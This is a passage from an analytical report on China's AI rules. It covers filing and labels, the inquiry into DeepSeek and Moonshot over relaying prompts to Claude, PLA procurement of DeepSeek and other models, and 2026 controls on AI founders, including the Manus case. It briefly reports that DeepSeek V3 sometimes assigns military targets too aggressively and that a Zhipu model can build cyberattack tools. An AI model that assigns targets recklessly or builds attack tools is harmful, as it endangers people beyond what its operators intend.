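The separate list of algorithms is much longer, with 5,822 entries from 3,787 organizations in November 2025. Tencent had 33 entries and DeepSeek only two. DeepSeek's first appeared in June 2024, so the regulator had information about the company seven months before R1 made it famous.

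### Labels on AI-made content

Since 1 September 2025, China has required two kinds of label on chatbot output. One is a visible or audible notice that AI made the text, image, recording or video, and the other is metadata in the file that software can read for the same information. Earlier rules already required labels on AI-made images and video. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* concludes that China's rules cover AI output more completely than those of any other jurisdiction it compares.

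Labels only help if they stay attached to the content, and a screenshot does not keep a label stored in the original file's metadata. In February 2026 the regulator was cracking down on false information that people had spread without AI labels, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (February 2026). The start-up also has to display its model's name and filing number prominently in the app or on the product's page.

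### Inspections and penalties

After the launch, the start-up has ten working days to report any change to the information it filed. Officials can inspect it and ask where its training data came from, how people labeled the data and how the algorithm works.

Most penalties come from older laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. Where those laws don't cover a violation, officials can issue a warning, criticize the company publicly or order it to correct the problem. If it refuses or the case is serious, they can suspend the service. Some violations can lead to police penalties or prosecution. Some app stores have also removed apps that did not comply with the rules and now ask for a registration number before they list a new one.

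In July 2026 the regulator announced the first results of a campaign against the misuse of AI applications. It had acted against more than 14,000 AI products and removed more than 6 million pieces of illegal information, according to Merits & Tree's July 2026 issue. The number of products is over six times the number of services and applications that had completed filing or registration by the end of October. The regulator may count small items, such as individual bots on a platform, as products, but the figure still suggests that many AI products reach the public without approval.

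### Politics, consumers and industry

Political control is the most prominent of the rules' several aims. The first item in Article 4 requires providers to uphold the "Core Socialist Values" and bans content that incites subversion or separatism or harms the nation's image. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which compares approaches to AI regulation, argues that China classifies risk mainly by a system's power to shape political discourse, not by the harm it could do to individual rights. The wording of Article 17 fits this claim, though the classification matters less when every service offered to the public has to file anyway.

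Regulators' audits have focused on how chatbots respond to politically sensitive questions. Carnegie suggests that officials may nonetheless have become more relaxed about chatbots because each answer goes to one person. A forbidden remark about Taiwan does less damage in a chatbot's answer than in a post seen by millions.

Many other provisions protect consumers. Providers must prevent discrimination, avoid collecting unnecessary personal information, handle complaints and keep minors from becoming dependent on their services. Separate rules for AI services that imitate human interaction took effect in July 2026. One of the 133 services that completed their filings in September and October was of this kind.

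The rules are also meant to help the industry grow. They encourage companies to develop their own algorithms and chips, and the research exemption spares developers the paperwork until they have something to launch. Shenzhen pays companies up to 1 million yuan for each algorithm they register, so the start-up could receive a subsidy for complying. This gives small companies a reason to register before they launch.

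### Severe risks

Binding rules cover severe risks, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks or a loss of human control over AI, much less thoroughly. The Interim Measures mention neither. They also exempt internal use, so a lab could train a dangerous model and use it for its own work without filing anything.

Other binding texts go a little further. The technical standard requires providers to have ways of responding quickly to emergencies, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025. Article 20 now directs the state to "strengthen risk monitoring and assessment" for AI, as *Boiling the Frog* (2026) quotes it. That clause instructs the government but does not itself set limits on companies' models. China also has an ethics review system that applies broadly to AI.

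Regulators are working on rules for AI agents. These could require filing, testing and product recalls in sensitive sectors, while office and entertainment uses would depend mostly on self-assessment. Regulators also plan a mandatory safety standard for agents. In October 2026, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* still scored China's existing rules at zero for their coverage of agents.

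Much of the explicit work on severe risks is voluntary. Around the time DeepSeek released R1, sixteen companies announced safety commitments similar to those AI companies from around the world had made at a Seoul summit in May 2024. A few weeks later, China launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which describes itself as a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. Xi has also warned the Politburo of unprecedented risks from AI. But the Interim Measures do not make a filing depend on whether a company keeps its safety commitments. A chatbot can fail its filing for giving politically forbidden answers, but no known pass mark covers its ability to help with a cyberattack.

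### The inquiry into DeepSeek and Moonshot

In September 2026 the regulator turned its attention to what Chinese AI companies do with their users' prompts. On 10 September Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, accused seven Chinese developers of relaying customers' requests to Claude in order to collect its answers. Training one model on another's answers is called distillation. Anthropic's report describes about 190 million exchanges, according to *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026). Alibaba accounted for more than 151 million, Moonshot for about 23 million and DeepSeek for more than 12 million, all of those within 14 days in July.

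The Cyberspace Administration then began investigating whether sensitive user data had reached Anthropic this way, according to people with knowledge of the matter cited in The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*. It summoned all seven companies but soon focused on DeepSeek and Moonshot because of the examples in Anthropic's report, and questioned employees of both. Some prompts came from real users who did not know where their prompts were being sent, and some contained information related to military sites, according to the Israeli news site ynet (2026). Other Chinese AI companies started their own audits, according to Rahmoune's *IA : en Chine, DeepSeek et Moonshot visés par une enquête* (2026).

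It is unclear whether the two companies broke Chinese law. Anthropic, which claims they passed on prompts, could see the traffic on its own servers but also has a commercial interest in stopping distillation. Neither company had commented publicly when the news broke, and no finding or penalty was public by early December.

The regulator seems to have cared more about what the prompts could reveal to an American company than about the copying of Claude. If copying had been its main concern, Alibaba would have been the obvious target, because its traffic was more than four times that of DeepSeek and Moonshot combined.

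The April 2023 draft of the rules barred providers from giving users' input to others unless another law allowed it. The final text bars them only from doing so "illegally", so the regulator may have to rely on China's data-transfer laws instead.

### How much hold the rules give the state

The rules can be read as treating AI as a consumer and media product. The legal and media scholars Zou and Zhang say the Interim Measures deal mainly with the content of public-facing services. The research exemption, the labels, the complaint procedures, the rules on minors and the pace of approvals all fit this reading.

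Others see the rules as a way to shape the labs themselves. Jamestown Foundation's *Strategic Snapshot* summarizes an article by Alex Colville, who argues that regulation has made DeepSeek "a perfect tool" for guiding public opinion. The content rules affect development because they cover training data as well as answers. A lab that wants to sell one model everywhere has a reason to build the restrictions in from the start. But the rules also permit a lab to train a less restricted model for its own use, so Colville's argument is stronger for a lab's public products than for its work as a whole.

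The September inquiry is better evidence of the regulator's power over the labs. The regulator could summon seven major developers within days of a foreign company's report, and it does not need a court to act. It can also learn a good deal about their data and methods through filings and inspections. Any lab that depends on Chinese customers has to take this power seriously.

The first reading better describes the purpose of the rules, and the second describes a power that comes with them. The regulator's power is mainly to keep a product off the market or take it down. The Interim Measures do not let it choose a lab's research goals or move its researchers to another project, so a well-funded lab could continue its research even if it lost its Chinese users.

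The nuclear program had no public product to license, and the Second Ministry knew what the Ninth Institute was working on because it had assigned the work. The internet regulator usually receives a company's documents only when the company wants to launch a public product, so a lab that uses its best model only internally has nothing to file for that model.

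## How civilian AI reaches the military

China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), gets AI from state arms makers, private companies and universities. It buys systems through public tenders, pays for university research, and can download openly released models such as DeepSeek's for free. China promotes these links through military-civil fusion, a policy that aims to move technology, people and resources between civilian and military institutions.

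### Origins and institutions

*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) traces military-civil fusion to 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged state arms makers to also produce civilian goods, to help the economy and make the companies more efficient. Hu Jintao introduced military-civil fusion itself in 2007, and Xi Jinping made it a main part of his defense policy. Xi wants the military to draw on the technology of the whole economy, and he wants civilian suppliers to compete with the state arms makers, which have long been inefficient.

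In January 2017 the party set up a central commission for military-civil fusion, headed by Xi. The industry ministry oversees the "Seven Sons of National Defense", universities that work closely with the PLA. China Electronics Technology Group (CETC), a state-owned maker of military electronics, has dozens of research institutes and hundreds of commercial subsidiaries, and builds civilian technology into military systems. The PLA advertises contracts on its own procurement website. Officials now use the term "military-civil fusion" less often in public, but their goals for the arms industry have stayed the same.

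### Who wins the contracts

McFaul, Bresnick and Chou of CSET collected 2,857 notices in which the PLA announced the winners of AI-related contracts between January 2023 and December 2024. They found the notices with keyword searches and language models, and checked some of the results by hand. Their definition of AI is broad and includes drones, logistics systems and virtual reality.

The notices name 1,560 winners, and the study classifies the 338 that won at least two contracts. It gives no usable total for the state-owned companies' contracts, but its other figures imply about 410.

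| Type of supplier | Suppliers | Contracts | Published value | Average published value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | 40 | about 410 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Companies that report no state ownership | 243 | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |
| Universities and research institutes | 55 | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |

Companies that report no state ownership won almost half of these contracts, while state-owned companies won about a quarter of them but 63 percent of the money. Of the 15 suppliers with the most contracts, 11 were state-owned companies or research institutions with ties to the arms industry. CETC alone won 90 contracts. An earlier CSET study found that most of the PLA's suppliers of AI equipment were private companies founded after 2010.

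The study did not classify suppliers that won only one contract, though together they won more than two-fifths of all the contracts. Many of them were probably small private companies, so the private share of public contracts may be higher than the table suggests. But the table leaves out secret purchases, which the PLA does not publish, and state-owned companies probably win more of those because they already have the necessary clearances.

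A company can also report no state ownership and still have close ties to the state. iFlytek Digital won 20 contracts, the most of any private company. It was a subsidiary of the speech-recognition company iFlytek until 2021, and iFlytek executives were among its owners after the sale. iFlytek had helped build the government's surveillance systems in Xinjiang and Tibet.

The 2,090 public contract notices that give a price add up to only $535.5 million over two years, while China spends several hundred billion dollars a year on its military. The number of contracts is growing, though. The PLA published 1,039 award notices from May to December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, an increase of about 20 percent (the study reports 16 percent).

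### From tender to delivery

A military unit begins a purchase by publishing a request for what it wants. Suppliers bid, and the PLA later announces the winner along with the most competitive bids. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined thousands of these requests from 2023 and 2024 to see what the PLA wanted for command, communications, cyber operations, reconnaissance and targeting.

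Shanghai Jiao Tong University, a leading civilian university, won one contract for a maritime "kill web", a network that connects sensors and weapons so that they can share targets. According to OODA Loop's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI*, this was the university's seventh public defense contract for AI since the start of 2023, and it won seven more by the end of 2024. Its other projects were meant to help the military track fast-moving targets and quickly generate designs for underwater drones. Public information about the kill web ends with the contract award, so outsiders do not know whether the university delivered a working system.

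It is clearer how a drone made by Sichuan Tengden, a private company, reached the military. A former deputy director of a state aircraft design institute, who had helped design the J-10 fighter, founded the company in 2016. It soon received large investments from the regional governments of Fujian and Guangxi. Tengden then sold its TB-001 combat drone to the PLA Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based nuclear missiles. The Rocket Force has flown the drone on reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan.

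McFaul and colleagues describe Tengden as one of the first known companies outside the state sector to supply the PLA with a complete weapons system. The company still depended heavily on the state, which had trained its founder and provided much of its capital before the military became its customer.

### Universities and joint research

The Seven Sons won 114 of the research institutions' 423 contracts, and institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences won another 92. One of those institutes, the Changchun Institute of Optics, also works on the secret lithography machine, so a single institute can serve both the chip program and the PLA.

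Civilian universities won most of the rest. Tsinghua won seven contracts, including one for software that generates virtual targets for testing drones. East China Normal University won five, including one for software that helps unmanned vehicles interpret their surroundings. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank that rates Chinese universities by their military ties, had classified East China Normal as low risk.

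Universities also work with the arms industry through joint research agreements. Shanghai Jiao Tong has signed agreements with the state aircraft and shipbuilding groups, and Tsinghua with two state groups that make missiles and spacecraft. Two automation institutes of the Academy of Sciences run national key laboratories and work with universities in China and abroad. Such cooperation can give arms makers access to civilian researchers without a public tender, so contract counts miss some of it.

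Academic papers and patents show what researchers are trying to build, but some of their claims are hard to believe. In October 2025 Reuters reported that researchers at Xi'an Technological University claimed a DeepSeek-powered system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and that human planners would need 48 hours. Reuters could not verify this, and the comparison would mean little unless someone checked how good the assessments were. Beihang University, one of the Seven Sons, filed a patent for using DeepSeek to help drone swarms decide how to attack small aircraft and other drones.

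### DeepSeek and other models in military tenders

Several military tenders name commercial language models. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes some of them. A November 2026 report by two US House committees describes others, and IANS summarizes that report in *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026).

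| Date | Models | What the military wanted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Zhipu's GLM | Models for an office network that it could adapt | IANS |
| March 2025 | DeepSeek and others | A cyber range, where staff practice attacks on computer systems | McFaul and Bresnick |
| May 2025 | DeepSeek-70B, Qwen-32B | 16 Nvidia H100 chips for research on electromagnetic and infrared signals | McFaul and Bresnick |
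| August 2025 | DeepSeek | Translation, document writing, and analysis of flight paths and images | McFaul and Bresnick |
| January 2026 | DeepSeek and Qwen | Servers for a command system | IANS |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax | Software development and AI agents on a network without internet access | IANS |
| July 2026 | DeepSeek or Qwen | Help with medical records and clinical decisions | IANS |

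Other notices were for DeepSeek models to control groups of unmanned vehicles and to support "psychological attack" and propaganda. The House report also cites a 10 July notice for a cyber range with DeepSeek. That notice's requirements for "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration" match the wording of the March 2025 notice, so both may belong to the same project.

Estimates of how often DeepSeek appears in military records differ widely. Reuters saw a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that indicated use of DeepSeek and only one that mentioned Qwen. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* found dozens of procurement documents over six months. An American official counted more than 150 references, but that figure also covers organizations in the arms industry. All of these counts are tiny compared with the roughly 25,000 notices that Jamestown Foundation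 says appear on the PLA's platform every day. They may still understate DeepSeek's use, because a unit with its own computers can download a model without issuing a tender.

PLA researchers favor DeepSeek's models because they run on Chinese chips and need less computing power than comparable American models. In February 2025 the state arms maker Norinco presented a DeepSeek-powered vehicle, the P60, that can carry out support tasks on its own at 50 kilometers per hour. Jamestown also found some PLA researchers who worry that outsiders could manipulate openly released software. Others report that DeepSeek's V3 model sometimes assigns targets too aggressively.

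Some of this military literature seems poorly informed and is better evidence of interest in DeepSeek than of working weapons. Experts at an army academy consider R1 too large for small drones and recommend V3 as smaller, but the two models are the same size. A paper on drones puts DeepSeek's model at one-eighth the size of GPT-4, although OpenAI has never published GPT-4's size.

### Does DeepSeek work for the military?

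In June 2025 a senior State Department official, speaking anonymously, accused DeepSeek of willingly supporting China's military and intelligence operations. The official said the support went "above and beyond open-source access" and included technology services for PLA research institutions, according to Reuters' *DeepSeek Aids China's Military And Evaded Export Controls*. Reuters could not verify the procurement data behind the claim.

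China's government rejects American accusations against its AI companies in general terms. When the United States barred its civilian agencies from buying DeepSeek's products in October 2026, China's commerce ministry accused Washington of suppressing Chinese businesses "under the pretext of national security". It said the companies provided safe services and obeyed the laws of the countries where they operated, according to China Daily's *China opposes US restrictions on DeepSeek* (2026). The statement did not address the claim about the PLA. When Reuters asked in 2025 about military uses of AI, neither DeepSeek nor China's defense ministry responded.

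A military unit can use a public model without its developer's help or knowledge. It can download the weights, hire a contractor to install the model on an isolated network, and adapt it with the unit's own data. A developer working for the military would be more involved, for example by signing a contract with the PLA, training a model on military data, supplying a version that nobody else can get, or sending engineers to maintain it.

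Most of the public evidence on DeepSeek fits the first case. The contracts that Jamestown found for DeepSeek-based tools went mainly to other private companies. One of the largest went to Shanxi 100 Trust, a hardware company that builds systems around Huawei chips. Several tenders accept more than one developer's models, which would make little sense if the PLA had commissioned a special version. The DeepSeek-70B in the May 2025 request is presumably a model that DeepSeek built on one from the American company Meta and released publicly that January.

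Reuters' *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) reports, from a review of more than 80 papers and patents, that Chinese military researchers trained Chinese systems on the outputs of OpenAI and Anthropic models. Military researchers can therefore use a company's models without its cooperation, so a mention of DeepSeek in a Chinese patent or tender is weak evidence that the company cooperates with the PLA.

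DeepSeek itself would have to provide the technology services that the State Department official described, and no public document confirms them. The American government may have better secret evidence, and the 2026 report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China has a classified annex. But the public evidence does not show that DeepSeek has built anything to order for the military.

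There is more reason to suspect that Zhipu has a direct link to the military. The House committees reported that people associated with a PLA cyber intelligence unit had visited the company's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees took the visits as a sign that Zhipu and the unit had a regular line of contact, a judgment they made with only "moderate confidence", and did not say what the visitors discussed. A cyber unit would have an obvious interest in Zhipu's newest open model, which can build complete cyberattack tools on its own, according to an American developer cited by the House Homeland Security Committee. The unit could have downloaded that model without visiting, so the visits suggest that it wanted something more, such as technical help or early access.

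iFlytek Digital is a clear case of a company working to military order. It won a PLA contract to develop a speech processing and translation system and another for a system to support decisions. No comparable contract between the PLA and DeepSeek is public.

### Does military-civil fusion work?

The argument that fusion works rests on the number and speed of the new suppliers. Companies that report no state ownership won 61 percent of the contracts they are known to have bid on, almost the same as the 63 percent for state-owned companies. This suggests real competition, although the contract notices leave out many losing bids. A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defense think tank, compares the policy with China's support for electric cars, in which the state helped many competing companies early on. It argues that incentives, certifications and procurement platforms turn commercial companies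 such as the robot maker Unitree into military suppliers.

Companies registered as military suppliers can get subsidies, and a public contract can lead to private ones with higher profit margins. Many procurement requests set short development times so that the military can test ideas quickly and fairly cheaply, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. Jamestown suggests that private companies won most of the DeepSeek contracts because state-owned companies are slower to adopt new technology.

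Established suppliers still have advantages, however. For decades only state arms makers could compete for most major weapons contracts, and the PLA usually awarded them without open bidding. McFaul and colleagues find that barriers for newcomers remain high and that the state still shields its arms makers from competition, especially for major weapons.

Secrecy rules help the established companies too. A supplier needs permission to work on classified projects, and Shanxi 100 Trust could compete with state-owned companies partly because it had that permission. Many of its private competitors are small. Of the 214 companies in the CSET study with less than $10 million in registered capital (the amount shareholders have committed to invest), all but six report no state ownership.

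It is also unclear how much of the change is due to the policy. Of the private companies in the study, 73 were founded between 2015 and 2017, when Xi was promoting military-civil fusion but Chinese technology companies were also booming. Some of them would probably have supplied the PLA without the policy, since the military is a large customer that wanted AI.

Military-civil fusion seems to work best for small drones, software and data analysis, where a new company can offer a finished product. It has done much less to open the market for major weapons. The frontier labs are largely outside this supplier system. Of the 331 suppliers whose headquarters CSET could locate, only five are in Zhejiang, the province where DeepSeek and Alibaba are based, compared with 97 in Beijing. The PLA is interested in both companies' models, but it can use the open ones without making the developers defense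 contractors.

### Which way the technology flows

In China's nuclear program, state institutes built the bomb for the military, and civilian uses came later. Frontier AI has developed in the opposite order. As far as McFaul and Bresnick know, commercial labs rather than the government develop the country's most capable models. These labs build models for customers around the world, and the PLA and its contractors then adapt them.

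The PLA has little financial leverage over DeepSeek. DeepSeek's second funding round alone raised nearly thirty times the published value of all the AI contracts in the CSET study. The PLA would have to make very large secret purchases to matter as much financially to a frontier lab as its investors do.

Openly released models such as Qwen are available to China's rivals on the same day as to the PLA. Airbnb, the American home-rental company, told the House committees that it runs customized Qwen models on computers in the United States for customer support, and a Chinese command system may soon run models from the same family. By contrast, when China got the bomb, only four other countries had it. Because rivals can use the same models, any military advantage has to come from the PLA's own data, weapons and training.

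This arrangement depends on the labs continuing to publish their best models. If DeepSeek or Alibaba withheld a new model's weights, the PLA could not run the model on an isolated network unless it negotiated a contract with the company or the government ordered the company to hand the model over.

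## Controls on researchers, founders and foreign buyers

The people who build China's frontier models work mostly for private companies, and some of them own large parts of those companies. In 2026 the Chinese state greatly increased its control over whether they may travel abroad and to whom they may sell their businesses. Some of these controls are based on published regulations and decisions, but only journalists' unnamed sources have described the rest.

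| 2026 | Measure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| March | Officials tell two founders of the start-up Manus not to leave China | Unnamed sources |
| April | The planning agency orders Meta to undo its purchase of Manus | Official decision |
| May | Leading AI staff at private companies reportedly need approval to travel abroad | Unnamed sources |
| June | New rules on overseas investment | Published regulation, in force since 1 July |
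| July | Officials discuss limits on who may fund AI start-ups | One unnamed source |
| July | Exit bans for some violations of export rules | Published regulation, in force since 15 September |
| September | Some executives' spouses and children reportedly need approval to travel abroad | Unnamed sources |

### Approval to travel

In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that top AI specialists at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, needed official approval to go abroad. The restrictions dated from the beginning of the year, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's later reporting. The government has not published a list of the people affected or its grounds for refusing approval.

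Such approval has long been normal in the state sector. Newtalk's *愈管愈寬！* (2026), an article from Taiwan, explains that China already restricted foreign travel by nuclear scientists, senior managers of state companies and important university researchers, and in some cases by their families. Extending the practice to employees of private companies is new. Much of China's AI elite made its career at technology giants and start-ups after ChatGPT appeared, so a system that covered only state employees would have missed most of it.

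The published law came later, in a regulation on leaving and entering the country issued on 22 July. In it, the State Council (2026) set out three grounds for an exit ban. Two cover fraud with travel documents and illegal acts abroad that endanger national security, and these bans last from six months to three years. The third applies to Chinese citizens who violate rules on export control or technology trade in ways that may endanger the country's "industrial security" or "technological security". The commerce ministry and other departments can impose this ban without going to court, and the clause sets no maximum length. They must normally give the person written reasons and explain how to seek redress, but they need not tell the person anything if doing so might affect national security.

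This third ground requires a violation, so it does not cover an engineer with a clean record who has to ask permission to attend a conference in Singapore. The approvals that Bloomberg described must therefore rest on something else, perhaps internal instructions or pressure through employers. CISTEC (2026), a Japanese organization that advises companies on export controls, reads the clause more broadly, as a clear basis for officials to keep people in the country whenever they see a threat to national security, even if nobody has broken an export rule. The wording does not go that far, though its reference to "other regulations" gives officials considerable discretion.

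Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, said officials could define such offenses vaguely and adjust them easily, according to AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). He also said outsiders would learn what the rules meant only from actual cases. The state newspaper Global Times called the regulation a refinement of existing rules and complained that foreign media had ignored its practical measures, such as better warnings about dangerous destinations.

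Exit bans were already common. The human rights group Safeguard Defenders counted some 136,000 court verdicts imposing them in the previous year, ten times as many as five years earlier, according to *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026). People often learn of a ban only when they try to leave. The count covers court cases of all kinds, so it does not show how many AI specialists face restrictions.

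On 28 September, two weeks after the regulation took effect, Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now also needed permission to travel abroad, even for a short trip. Officials had informed several people in the industry and planned to add more names over time. According to Newtalk's *怕都跑去美國？* (2026), the measures are not a complete travel ban, and Bloomberg could not establish whether they apply to the families of all restricted staff.

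The regulation's articles on exit bans do not mention relatives, so the reported family rule goes further than the published text and depends entirely on Bloomberg's sources. Such a rule makes sense mainly as a way to ensure that travelers return, since an executive whose children remain in China is less likely to take a job in California. The reports are plausible because China already used this practice in the state sector, but nobody outside the government can say how many people are affected.

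### Manus moves to Singapore

China's best-documented intervention in an AI deal concerns Manus, an AI agent that can browse the internet, do research and write reports with little supervision. A Chinese disputes lawyer traced the company's history in an analysis for Chambers, a publisher of legal guides. Butterfly Effect, the company behind Manus, started in April 2022 in Beijing, where engineers built an early version of the product. A Singapore company with the same name followed around 2023. Manus opened to invited users in March 2025 and grew quickly. That spring it raised $75 million in a round led by Benchmark, an American venture capital firm.

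In mid-2025 Butterfly Effect moved its headquarters and core team to Singapore and laid off staff in China. By December it had 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco, and its annual recurring revenue had passed $100 million. TikTok and the fashion retailer Shein had also set up in Singapore when they came under scrutiny from Beijing or Washington, but neither escaped it (Fortune, 2026).

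On 29 December 2025 Manus announced that it was joining the American company Meta and would continue to operate from Singapore. Meta said that the start-up would close its operations in China. Press reports put the price at $2 billion to $2.5 billion, but the companies never disclosed it.

On 8 January, China's commerce ministry said it would assess whether the purchase complied with Chinese rules on export control, technology trade, outbound investment, cross-border data and cross-border acquisitions. In March the planning agency summoned two of the founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from Singapore to Beijing. Officials questioned them about possible violations of foreign investment rules and then told them they could not leave China, according to a Financial Times report summarized in Bloomberg Law's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026).

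The Wall Street Journal described the instruction as guidance, not a formal exit ban. China's foreign ministry said it was unaware of the matter, according to Caixin's *China Says It Has No Information on Reported Exit Ban* (2026), and the commerce ministry later said the same. The distinction probably made little difference to the founders, since few people would try to leave the country against such guidance while the agency was still reviewing their company.

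On 27 April the planning agency's office for reviewing the security risks of foreign investment prohibited Meta's purchase of the AI startup Manus and ordered the parties to undo it. The one-sentence decision gave no reasons. The Associated Press' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026) called the move unexpected, though Trivium China had predicted in January that the government would step in.

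### The legal grounds

An American company had bought a Singaporean one, so the planning agency needed a reason to treat the sale as foreign investment in China. It used the Foreign Investment Security Review Measures, which took effect in 2021. According to *The Meta-Manus deal* (Kenneth Zhou, 2026), the measures cover direct and indirect investment, and a foreign buyer must file in advance if it will gain control of a business in a sensitive field, such as important internet services or "key technologies". A buyer can have control with less than half of the shares if it can strongly influence the company's decisions, staff, finances or technology.

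A full review has three stages of 15, 30 and 60 working days, and officials can extend the last one. They can then clear the deal, clear it with conditions or prohibit it. If the parties have already completed a prohibited deal, they have to restore the situation that existed before the deal.

The order's wording suggests how the agency linked a business in Singapore to China. It prohibited the foreign acquisition of the Manus "project" and did not name a company. The Chambers lawyer infers that officials saw the research in Beijing, the move to Singapore and the sale to Meta as one continuous course of events, in which the legal owner changed but the product, technology and team stayed nearly the same. On this view, Meta had invested indirectly in a Chinese project. This explanation fits the wording, but the agency has never confirmed it.

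The security review is also the only legal ground that officials are known to have applied. In January the commerce ministry listed five areas to examine, but it announced no finding on any of them. In an export-control case, officials would have had to show that Manus's software was in the export catalogue, and public information does not establish whether it was. In a security review they only had to find an effect on national security, and Chinese law allows no appeal against the result. Morgan Lewis' *The Manus Decision* (2026) calls the case the first publicly confirmed use of the mechanism to unwind a cross-border AI deal.

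Kenneth Zhou, a lawyer in Beijing, thinks several concerns led to the decision. An American competitor would have obtained technology developed largely in China by Chinese engineers, along with the engineers themselves and data connected to China. The move to Singapore also looked like an attempt to avoid Chinese regulation. Data seems the weakest of these concerns, because Manus had turned toward customers abroad. The loss of people and technology is a more convincing reason, and so is a wish to deter others. The Chambers lawyer, who sympathizes with the decision, describes a "worrying pattern" of teams that build a product with China's cheap engineers and electricity and then leave to sell it to a large American company.

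The Chinese government blocked the sale of Manus even though the company was not a frontier lab. Its strength was coordinating several AI models to complete a task. Companies that train their own leading models can expect at least as much resistance if they try to sell to an American buyer.

Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, defended the decision, writing in its headline that this was not a ban on AI companies going abroad. It called the deal unusual and pointed to intense international competition in AI. Companies can still open offices and sell products in other countries, but the decision blocks them from moving a team and its technology out of China and then selling everything to a foreign company.

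### Undoing the purchase

Meta had owned Manus for four months when the order came. *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026) reported that by June Meta had cut Manus off from its data systems and told its staff to stop using the product, and that the founders were trying to raise $1 billion to buy the company back. A week later there was a different plan, under which the earlier investors HSG, ZhenFund and Tencent would buy Manus for $2 billion (The Business Times, *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta*, 2026). HSG is the former Chinese arm of the American firm Sequoia.

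In August Manus told users that it would delete some of the data created since 29 December, the day Meta acquired it. Affected users had until 23 August to copy their data, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). On 1 September the company became independent again under Xiao Hong, Ji Yichao and Zhang Tao. Caixin's *Manus正式恢复独立运营 创始团队重新掌舵* (2026) confirms the $2 billion price, close to what Meta had reportedly paid.

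China had no direct authority over a sale between companies in Singapore and the United States, and Singapore's government said that nothing in the case had broken its laws. But the Chinese government had authority over the original company in Beijing, in which Xiao still held 28 percent in early 2025, and over two founders who were in China when it told them to stay. It also had influence over investors such as Tencent that do most of their business in China. This leverage was evidently enough to make the order work abroad, although nobody can check whether Meta's engineers retain what they learned from Manus.

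Manus recovered quickly, and by June its revenue had reached a rate of about $500 million a year, five times the level at the time of the sale. In October it raised more than $500 million from a group led by Boyu Capital and IDG Capital, two firms that invest heavily in China, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026). Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund invested again. The announcement did not name Benchmark, which led the 2025 round.

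### The June rules on overseas investment

The Manus decision had to stretch a law on foreign investment into China to cover a company that had left. Five weeks later, on 1 June, the State Council published its *Regulations on Outbound Investment*, which deal with such departures directly. The regulations cover companies and individual residents who use assets, shares or financing to gain ownership or control of a business abroad. This would normally include a founder in Beijing who sets up a holding company in Singapore.

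Under Article 13, investors may not transfer technology that China bans from export, whether by sending engineers abroad, organizing jobs for them there, advising a foreign team remotely or training people across borders. If the export is restricted rather than banned, they need permission first. Article 15 lets officials review overseas investments for security risks and also review later sales of the assets.

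If a start-up followed Manus's path today, officials could examine the new Singapore company, the transfer of engineers and the eventual sale to a foreign buyer. They would no longer have to argue that an American purchase in Singapore was really an investment in China. Article 13 would still apply only to technology subject to export limits, but Article 15's security review has no such condition.

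The fines are small. An investor who puts 100 million yuan into a prohibited project and ignores an order to stop would pay between 500,000 and 1 million yuan, and the responsible managers up to 100,000 yuan each. Officials can also confiscate illegal gains, ban further overseas investment for up to three years and require the investor to dispose of the shares, which would be a much heavier loss than the fine.

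The rules' official aims include protecting investors as well as national security. They promise companies freedom to make their own investment decisions, and legal advice and consular help abroad. Most Chinese investments in foreign factories or mines will presumably go ahead as before. But a founder cannot easily know in advance whether a move affects national security, because the rules do not define the term.

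### Who may fund an AI start-up

*Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes meetings the commerce ministry held in June and early July with Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and other companies, mainly about foreign access to their models. According to one unnamed source, officials also raised possible new limits on who can fund Chinese AI start-ups. They discussed treating the theft or leaking of AI technology as an offense under the national security law.

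The proposal is far less certain than the June rules. Reuters did not report which investors the limits would affect, and it was unclear when or whether any of the restrictions under discussion would take effect. If the limits target foreign capital, they would apply at a much earlier stage than the Manus order did. Benchmark's investment gave an American firm a seat on Manus's board about eight months before the sale to Meta. A rule on funders could have blocked that investment and kept out a shareholder with strong reason to favor a sale to a large American company.

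Officials are making offshore structures less attractive. Chinese start-ups that want foreign investors have often set up a holding company in a place such as the Cayman Islands and listed it in Hong Kong. China's securities regulator now wants them to list as companies registered in mainland China, according to the law firm Withers. In June Manus was considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China, which would prepare it for a Hong Kong listing in 2027 or later. Reuters also reported that the government was investigating other AI start-ups that had moved abroad, to see whether they had broken export-control laws.

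### How this compares with the nuclear scientists

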